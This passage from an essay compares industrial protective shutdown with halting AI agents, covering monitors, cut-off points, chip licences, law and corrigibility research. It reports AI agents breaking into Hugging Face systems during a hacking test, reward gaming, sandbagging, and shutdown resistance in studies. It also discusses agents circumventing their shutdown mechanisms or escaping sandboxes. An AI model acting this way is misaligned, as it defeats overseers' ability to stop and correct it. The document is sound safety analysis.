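The European system, ETCS, goes further. If a train runs past the end of its movement authority, the computer brakes it to a stop and the driver has to acknowledge the trip. The train then needs a new movement authority to go forward under normal supervision. Without one, the driver has to use a special procedure, under the signaller's instructions and a low speed limit.

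### Who may restart a reactor

A reactor operator can reset a trip signal, but more senior people decide whether to restart the reactor. *Resetting Protective Devices*, a guide to operating practice, advises that staff should understand and correct the cause before they reset a protective device. This makes sense for a return to service, but it cannot apply to every reset during an accident, when a crew may need control of a valve long before anyone knows what went wrong.

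At Salem in 1983, an automatic trip failed, and the plant restarted before anyone noticed the failure three days later. That July, the NRC issued Generic Letter 83-28, which required every plant owner to describe how it would analyse an unplanned shutdown and decide when a restart was safe. NRC records show that plants also had to have instruments that recorded what had happened, so that staff could diagnose the cause and check that the safety equipment had worked.

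The order of events matters for such a review, because one fault can set off dozens of alarms almost at once. The Texas design would have logged signals in the right order even if they arrived only 5 milliseconds apart, according to the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*.

The authority needed for a restart rises with the seriousness of the event:

| Event | Who can allow a restart |
|---|---|
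| Staff know the cause and have corrected it, and the safety equipment worked | Plant management, after the post-trip review |
| Staff cannot explain the trip, or safety equipment did not work properly | Plant management, after an assessment by a group independent of the review team |
| The reactor exceeded a safety limit | The NRC |

The last row comes from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut it down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. The reactor may not run again until the NRC authorises it.

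Reactors rarely exceed their safety limits, because the limits are well beyond the trip setpoints. In a typical Westinghouse reactor, the coolant pressure limit is about 2,735 psi (189 bar) and the high-pressure trip is at 2,385 psi, so exceeding the limit would usually mean that the protection system had failed or acted too late. After most trips, the NRC's inspectors at the plant can ask questions, but the owner decides whether to restart. As part of its response to Salem, the NRC planned to improve its own judgement of which events should affect a restart.

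### The pressure to restart

A 1,000 MW reactor selling power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $1.2 million a day. Its owner loses that income during a shutdown, and the managers who decide on a restart are usually responsible for output as well as safety.

Xenon can add to the pressure to restart quickly, because it absorbs neutrons and builds up in the fuel for several hours after a trip. The operators of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design with little spare reactivity, have roughly half an hour to restart before xenon prevents it for about a day and a half. On a 700 MW unit, that delay costs about $1.3 million at the same price. If a crew needs an hour to find the cause of the trip, it has to accept that loss or restart without knowing the cause.

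Independent review is meant to keep these costs out of the decision. Reviewers should not be responsible for output, and they need the authority to keep the plant shut down. A plant's own review committee only partly meets the first condition, because its members work for the company that runs the plant. On the railway, a signaller who tells a driver to wait works for Network Rail rather than the train company, which helps, although Network Rail also has an interest in punctual trains.

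A regulator is further removed from the costs, but they can still influence its decisions. In autumn 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could check the reactor vessel's lid for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refuelling, and the two sides settled on 16 February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

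Davis-Besse then stayed shut for two years, until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004. The same agency had earlier let the plant run for weeks with a suspected fault. The damage explains much of the difference in treatment, but the burden of proof had also moved from NRC staff, who had to make a case for stopping the reactor while it was running, to the owner, who had to show that it was safe to start.

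A crew that expects a strict review, with days of questions, may hesitate to press the trip button. The NRC's count of unplanned scrams includes manual ones, so a cautious shutdown also counts against the plant. If a manual trip turns out to be unnecessary, a short review with no penalty would keep the crew willing to act, but an unexplained automatic trip deserves a longer review.

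## Building automatic stops for AI systems

AI could take over some of the work of plant operators without any change to the trips that protect the plant, because the trips respond to temperature, pressure and liquid level regardless of who or what is running the plant. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, often doesn't control a physical process. When it doesn't, its designers have to find a substitute for each part of a protection system.

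### An AI operator under conventional trips

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as operators of a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, which are automatic trips that each respond to one measurement. One interlock stops the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 K (75 °C). Six interlocks shut down the whole plant.

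The agents look for signs of a fault, work out the likely cause and propose up to three commands at a time. They may adjust a target temperature within a set range, change the production rate, start a standby pump or request emergency cooling. They cannot change a trip limit or bypass an interlock. Every command passes through the interlocks before it reaches a valve, so an active interlock overrides the agents' commands.

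Once tripped, the interlocks stay tripped until they are reset. Agents may ask to reset the five that do not shut down the plant, but only after the reading has moved well back inside its limit, which is 345 K for the heating interlock. The interlocks use separate measurements from the control system.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without agents, the plant stopped in 18. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop when the agents could act once after an alarm, and again only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. Each column is a different way of checking an agent's proposal before it went to the plant.

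| Model | No check | Second call to the same model | 30-minute simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The checks made little difference to the three more capable models. For Llama, the smallest model, fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure almost halved the number of stops. Vyas and Mercangöz suspect that the form the model had to fill in also steered it towards a usable command. A second opinion from the same model did not help Llama, perhaps because both calls made the same mistakes. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

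Agents sometimes made a fault worse. In an earlier round of tests, a drum was leaking and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes with no agent. The mistake reduced production, but the interlock still worked because it depended on the liquid level and not on the agent's diagnosis.

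The simulation was easier on both the agents and the interlocks than a real plant would be. The interlocks always measured the true state of the plant, and their limits did not come from a formal study of hazards. Simulated time also stopped while the agents were deciding. Mistral with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds per decision, and one pump failure led to a trip after about 414 seconds, so in a real plant the trip would probably have come before the agent acted.

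In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single permitted action could keep the plant within its limits. Stopping was the right result, and an agent that tried to keep the plant running would have been a worse operator.

Other developers give the same kind of authority to fixed rules. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the researchers' company, MSBAI. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each important one against hard limits before it reaches any equipment. They argue that a model's confidence in its answer cannot replace this check because that confidence shares the model's blind spots. Their strongest results are in aerodynamic simulation and tracking objects in orbit. For reactor control, parts of the design are still research goals.

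### Substitutes for each part

| Part | Westinghouse reactor | AI agent in software |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Pressure, flow, neutron flux | Requested actions, permissions, network traffic, scores from a monitor |
| Logic | Two of four channels past a setpoint | A fixed rule, or a score above a threshold |
| Actuator | Trip breakers and control rods | Revoked credentials, a closed session, cut network or computing power |
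| Safe state | Rods in, with cooling | No new actions, and unfinished work that harms nobody |
| Reset | An operator resets the trip; management or the NRC allows a restart | The user, the developer or, rarely, a public authority |

Permissions are the easiest substitute. If an agent may read only one folder and asks to open another, the computer can refuse at once, whatever the agent's reasons. The computer can also enforce a fixed limit on network traffic, such as no connections to outside addresses.

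Many harmful actions by AI agents look the same as useful ones. High pressure endangers a reactor vessel whatever caused it, but an agent that deletes 500 files may be doing exactly what its user wanted. A monitor needs context to tell the difference, so developers often use another language model to read the agent's actions and score how suspicious they look. The threshold for that score is the setpoint, and choosing it involves the usual trade-off between spurious trips and failures on demand.

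Long sessions make this trade-off harder. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and that its errors are independent. An agent that takes ten actions has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, but one that takes 1,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require the monitor to flag no more than one harmless action in 100,000, and it would then probably miss more harmful ones.

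### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another weakness of judging actions one at a time. Each step in a long session can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted, and OpenAI paused access to it.

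Before bringing it back, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. The safeguard closest to a protection system is a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the sequence appears to break a user's constraint or a safety limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

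OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gave no rates for detections or false alarms, and it judged the severity of the misses itself. It had also built the safeguards in response to the failures it replayed, so the test shows less about new kinds of failure. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

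The user decides whether to resume a paused session. This is convenient after a false alarm, but a user who wants the work finished may resume when it isn't safe, as a train driver may reset the brakes and carry on past a red signal. After a serious alarm, it would be safer for someone with no stake in the task to decide.

People decided on the original pause, and on the other pauses by AI developers in 2026 that Perez describes. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and put the model in isolated test environments, but development continued. That month Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and had frozen some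 training environments in April.

### Where to cut off an agent

Opening one breaker can drop all the control rods in a reactor. But an AI agent usually depends on several companies' equipment, and Perez lists six places where someone could halt it.

| Place | What can continue after a halt there | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
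| Connections to tools and services | The program, which may use another tool | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | A new copy elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests already under way | Model provider |
| The chips | Effects outside the machine | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Effects outside the machine | Electricity company or data centre |

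The order of the shutdown steps matters. For an agent that makes payments, it would make sense to revoke its credentials first, because that blocks new payments whatever the program does. Staff could then close the session and copy the records before shutting down the server, because cutting the power first could destroy the records needed to find out what happened.

Stopping an agent does not undo the messages it has sent, the orders it has placed or the records it has changed. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some in both places and others in neither. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the agent finish or reverse one small unit of work before it stops, much as a reactor's protective action runs to completion. But they have to plan this before an emergency, and it is risky if the agent's current task is the harmful one.

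A stop can also be far broader than the problem. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

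Protection engineers would say that this stop lacked selectivity. Anthropic also disputed the need for it, arguing that the method was narrow and already known. The order had no published legal basis or criteria for lifting it, although the return depended on a specific repair.

### Who stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were.

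The dates come from several accounts. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported when the behaviour began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers the halt. The software developer Simon Willison compiled the later steps in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

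| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that later led to the intrusion appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| Weeks before the intrusion | OpenAI misses several warning signs or does not act on them |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes it public, and OpenAI contacts the company about it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on one of its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
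| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke more credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents were responsible |

The campaign lasted roughly four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions, according to Dubach, who cites Hugging Face's technical timeline. Willison writes that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. To prevent this, the attack had to be detected within hours, and it was not.

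Hugging Face's software used a language model to sort security records, and several weak but unusual signals together pointed to an intrusion, SecurityBrief UK reported. The company then removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked credentials. Software did much of the detecting, but people were involved in the response, so it was not an automatic trip.

Hugging Face also ran into something like a spurious trip. It first asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked work on malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A filter that reacts to the subject of a request can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM, a Chinese model whose weights are public.

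The monitoring that worked was the victim's, and the victim had nothing to gain from letting the test continue. OpenAI was better placed to act because it controlled the models and the computers they ran on, but it identified its own agents only after the attack was over. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists as one lesson that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be "independent of one another".

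Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out most of the time when OpenAI could have acted on the warnings.

### Off-switches in AI chips

If the software controls fail, a stop could act on the chips instead. Perez cites two such proposals. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips with a security module that needs a regularly renewed licence key. In 2025 James Petrie and Aarne described chip firmware (built-in software) that would require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A later design by Petrie puts thousands of separate licence checks in each chip, so that defeating a few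 does not unlock the whole chip.

These designs are fail-safe in the same way as an air brake. The chip stops when permission does not arrive, so nobody has to get a stop signal through to it.

The drawback is that licences can act too slowly. If a licence lasts 14 days and a regulator decides to withhold the next one, the chip runs for another seven days on average. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control. Licences that last an hour would act in time, but then a broken network link or a fault in the licensing service could stop every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals and banks, which would be a very large common-cause failure.

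A chip also cannot easily distinguish dangerous programs from the others running on it, so withholding its licence stops them all. Chip licences are therefore better suited to backup, like the relays that trip every neighbouring breaker when one sticks, than to the main stop. They would also give the issuer great power over other people's computing, and that power needs its own safeguards against misuse. No law that Perez examined covers chips in operation. Export controls restrict only who can acquire them.

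### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out what stops AI systems in practice. He developed his method on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He settled disagreements by rules fixed beforehand and excluded 187 cases in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

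| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company, such as withdrawing the product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In about 80 per cent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Technical cut-offs, the nearest equivalent to a trip, account for 13 per cent of the stops and under 3 per cent of all incidents.

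The 80 per cent is not a failure rate like those of reactor trips or train protection, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include a cut-off that prevented harm. It also includes many harms, such as fake images, that an emergency stop could have done little about once they had spread. Calculating a failure rate would require a record of every time a stop was needed, including the times it worked, as the nuclear industry keeps for scrams.

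Of the 972 cases without a stop, Perez judged that one was available but unused in 340. He judged that a stop was possible in the other 632, but that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. For physical harms and for agents, technology was missing more often than authority. It was missing in 30 of the 35 cases that involved agents.

These judgements are less certain than the count of stops. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The share of legal gaps is high partly because he counted AI-generated fakes as a legal problem.

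He also found that systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. The rate was 32 per cent for agents and 18 per cent for systems with no autonomy. Most of these agents were physical machines such as self-driving cars, which already have regulators and brakes, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that work only in software.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running.

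Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. High-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

In reactor terms, the Act requires a manual trip switch but not an automatic trip. The closest it comes to a protection system is a recital that calls for built-in limits the AI system cannot override. Recitals are introductory passages that explain a law without creating duties.

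The Act also leaves the decision to stop mostly to companies. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the organisation relies largely on the provider's instructions. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, but none can order anyone to press the stop button. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

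These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the state order them to do so. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. This power covers running systems, but Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it.

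The United States had no federal law on stopping AI systems as of early October 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would apply to developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- end access to it
- suspend a particular pattern of use
- shut a system down.

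The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined kind of incident. The developer would have to keep the model and its operating records, which would help investigators. The bill does not cover the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program, and it does not specify the order of the steps. It was still with a subcommittee.

State laws mainly require reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, as does New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Both set a 24-hour deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

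Another California bill, the PAUSE Act, came closer to an automatic trip but did not become law. It would have required a companion chatbot to stop talking to a user who showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, and not resume until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill specified a setpoint, a latch and a person to carry out the reset.

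## Where AI differs from a reactor, a grid and a train

California's PAUSE Act could specify a setpoint because a distressed user types the warning signs into the conversation. Few dangers from AI are so easy to detect, which is one reason to doubt that protective shutdown carries over from industry to AI. But reactors, grids and trains are each hard to stop in a different way, and AI shares some of their difficulties.

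### Four types of stop

Perez sorts stops into four types, with AI agents as the last.

| Type | How it stops | Who may stop it | What justifies a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | At once, and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard that anyone can see |
| Process plant | In a planned order, because an abrupt stop can cause a toxic release | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds that engineers set in advance |
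| Railway | Through brakes, alarms and signals that staff must coordinate | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers decide | Rules for each role |
| Agentic AI | In parts, while earlier effects remain | Developer, user company and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the regulated company's own judgement |

A reactor is most like a process plant, because its cooling must continue after the control rods drop. A power grid is most like a railway, because disconnecting one line changes the load on the others.

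Perez argues that stopping a system depends on institutions as well as machinery, because someone must have the authority to stop it, recognise the evidence and be willing to act. He gives the example of an escalator near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign caused the faster response.

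He goes too far in concluding that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem. Disconnecting a short circuit in a tenth of a second requires engineering, however authority is allocated. But institutions decide who sets and checks a relay, and institutional mistakes contributed to the failures at Salem and in Spain.

### No agreed measure of danger

Neutron flux rises in a runaway chain reaction regardless of the cause, and engineers can calculate how much the fuel will tolerate, but no instrument measures how dangerous an AI agent is. Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its billions of internal numbers. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody can guarantee how a system will behave just by observing it from outside. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

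An AI shutdown system could trip on permissions and actions instead of intentions. A model only produces output, and a separate program sends the email or makes the payment. Perez points out that because this program is conventional software, revoking a credential or closing an account will stop it, whatever the model produces. Reactors also trip on substitutes, such as the calculated limit that guards against a film of steam on the fuel.

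A reactor's readings are a better stand-in for danger than a list of forbidden actions, because physics ties the readings to the danger. Such a list covers only what its writers foresaw, and it misses harm done through a series of permitted steps. Monitors can catch some of these cases. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That warning is useful, but if each step takes a fraction of a second, only an automatic trip could act on it. The monitor also missed about one violation in 19, and reactor trip systems are thought to fail far less often.

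Fixed limits therefore suit the most serious actions, which designers can list and block outright. Monitors can cover the rest, though with a higher error rate.

### No obvious safe state

A stopped agent may leave scheduled tasks running elsewhere, and people may depend on the work it was doing. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computers, shutting down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to regain their capacity.

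Reactors, which produce decay heat after shutdown, and the humanoid robot share this difficulty. Engineers deal with it by defining a safe state for each process and providing the equipment to maintain that state. An agent's designers can do the same for each kind of task.

Perez suggests delaying irreversible actions. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, and a computer could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. Stopping the AI during the delay would leave much less to repair. Because delays have drawbacks, he would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies waiting and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

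He also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. This service would serve the same purpose as a reactor's backup diesel generators. An organisation that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand would struggle to provide this service.

These measures suit an agent with a narrow job, such as paying invoices. Nobody can work out in advance a safe state for every task a general-purpose agent might do, but its designers can limit how much unfinished or irreversible work it has under way at once.

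### Many copies and many owners

A reactor stands in one place, and its operators know where the trip breakers are. An AI model is software, so copies can run on several companies' servers at once. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- It gains power faster than people can react.
- People do not notice the danger in time.
- It has no single point of failure.
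- Other valuable things depend on it.
- It can defend itself.
- It can copy itself or expand.

The essay also questions who "we" are. Someone whose income depends on a system has a reason to oppose switching it off.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's legal duties. The company that trained the model may still be running it, so, as Perez points out, the duty to stop the system can pass to the party less able to stop it.

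Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute. Containing the Conficker worm, which spread from November 2008, required joint work by antivirus companies, internet address registries and service providers. One participant said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Power grids offer a partial answer, since they also have many owners. Each relay trips its own breaker based on its own measurements, without waiting for a central decision, and common standards govern the settings. An AI provider, a cloud company and a payment service could each stop their own part in the same way. Short-lived credentials would also help with copies, because a copy without a valid credential could keep computing but could not use services that check for one.

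Perez would require each company that controls a site where an agent can be halted to keep a working way to stop it, under a joint plan agreed before deployment. A public agency could order a stop in an emergency, and the order would expire unless the agency renewed it with new evidence. The system would work best where the companies are within a regulator's reach, and would do little about a person running a freely available model on their own computers.

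If many services cut off agents in response to the same false alarm, their independent stops can also add up to a larger failure, as relay trips have in blackouts.

### An agent can anticipate its shutdown

A train's only resistance to stopping is its momentum, but a capable AI agent might study its own shutdown mechanism and look for a way around it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests.

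These tests have limits. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines what he considers the most comprehensive study, in which researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems. The study covered only this task, in which nothing could cause serious harm. Most of the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came from a single model. A team at Google DeepMind also found that three models no longer resisted shutdown once they were told exactly how to let it happen.

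Instructions to allow shutdown do not always help. Perez notes that in the original study most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction moved from the user's message to the standing instructions that normally outrank it. He also cautions that the test situations are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models records of software tasks with stop requests inserted. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In many of these cases the model simply continued the task, which is a failure to stop but not an attack on the stopping mechanism.

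According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), nobody has confirmed shutdown resistance outside controlled research, and the tests do not show that models want to survive. Perez thinks the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed that the problem now exists outside the laboratory. The two views are compatible because the agents in that intrusion escaped their test environment, which is different from defeating an order to stop.

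Even weak evidence justifies putting the stop outside the agent's control, like the interlocks in the simulated chemical plant. The agent should also not be able to decide whether a valid stop command applies to it.

An AI agent's designers have to allow for the agent itself working against the shutdown system, whereas a reactor's designers face an intelligent opponent only when someone attacks the plant, as with Triton. A second monitor adds little protection if the same trick deceives both, and a sufficiently capable agent might persuade a person to disable the stop.

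### Could an AI have an inherent shutdown?

In the EBR-II reactor, the heat that was a sign of danger also lowered the power. Nothing comparable happens in a computer, which runs equally well whether or not its program is doing harm.

Designers can remove particular hazards, which the IAEA calls inherent safety. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it. A fixed limit on computing time will also stop an agent eventually, but at the same point whether its work is harmless or dangerous.

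Another possibility is to build the willingness to stop into the AI. Researchers call this corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a corrigible agent should:

- tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures that break
- preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

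The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a narrower version, which he calls the shutdown problem. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An example shows why this is hard. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 points and being shut down before it finishes at 0, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 5 points. If it can cut the chance to 10 per cent, it can expect 9, so it interferes. If being shut down is worth 12 points instead, the agent can expect 11 by leaving the button alone but gets 12 by pressing it. The agent has no reason to interfere only when both outcomes are worth the same to it, and any change in the task's prospects makes them unequal.

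Thornley proved a general version of this under six assumptions about how an agent chooses. Thorstad singles out the assumption that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it tampered with the button. The proof wouldn't cover an agent that objected to tampering itself, whatever the results. He compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when asked. Thorstad also doubts that ordinary goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because it may care about human welfare as well as its task. He warns that the technical remedies so far make models perform worse.

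Other results suggest that a single scale of rewards is the wrong approach. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five corrigibility criteria across a certain class of situations. Perez cites related work in which the order to stop must rank above every other goal, because no finite penalty for disobeying would always be large enough.

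An agent with such a ranking would still need an external stop. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other assurance has failed. Faulty training that gave an AI the wrong goals may also have failed to make it corrigible, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Conitzer's safety valve

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) reverses the usual approach and considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, an idea other researchers had also explored. Useful work would be a secondary goal. An AI too weak to reach the off switch would do the work, while one with dangerous abilities could reach the switch and would turn itself off, much as a relief valve opens when pressure gets too high.

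The design places one sandbox, a closed computing environment, inside another. The AI starts in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. The off switch is between the two sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as its makers can build it, while the inner one is deliberately weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could quickly escape it.

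For example, developers worried about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the internet could set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit, and tell the AI about it. To detect an ability to manipulate people, they could set puzzles about what other people think. Solving the puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the staff, so that the AI reaches the switch first.

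If the AI's only goal were to press the button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down, whereas if its only goal were to be shut down, it might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button. He also wants the AI to do this quickly and with little effect on anything else, which is hard to specify precisely.

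An AI with the goal of triggering its own shutdown has no reason to hide, which is the main advantage of this approach over an ordinary alarm. A monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour, by contrast, has to catch an AI that may try to avoid detection. Developers could also combine this goal with other safety methods.

Conitzer raises several objections himself:

- Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. Competition could push them to take greater risks each time.
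- The AI might develop other goals or misunderstand the one it has. If its training taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown to finish its work first.
- It might help other AIs to shut down before stopping itself, if it reasoned that similar AIs would then do the same for it.
- People might come to depend on an AI that later finds a way to turn itself off. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves immediately or never.
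- The AI might waste effort on escaping. He thinks designers could make it give up after a short attempt.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) raises another problem. If training rewards steps towards shutdown, an AI may learn to value the steps themselves, and could then stay on to keep collecting the rewards.

Conitzer also sets out what it would take to guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI under this scheme. Four things would have to hold for every dangerous combination of abilities:

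- A weaker combination is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- Developers then stop building stronger AI.

The guarantee follows easily from these assumptions, but the assumptions are hard to meet. Developers would have to foresee every dangerous ability, and abilities would have to grow without large jumps. Perez objects that no engineer can ensure that the last assumption holds, because it concerns what people will do.

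The proposal is less like a relief valve than its name suggests. Engineers can bench-test a valve to measure the pressure at which it opens. Nobody has a comparable scale for an AI's abilities, and a realistic test would need an AI close to the dangerous level. The AI's goals might also change with further training, much as the RBMK's feedback changed over time. The proposal could still be worth adding as a backup, but it doesn't justify weakening the outer sandbox.

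### False stops and looser limits

If the inner sandbox opened too easily, a harmless AI would keep turning itself off. Every kind of stop has this problem, and the cost depends on how much it stops. By the same reasoning as for reclosing a power line, a stop is worthwhile when the chance p that the danger is real satisfies:

p > C / (C + H)

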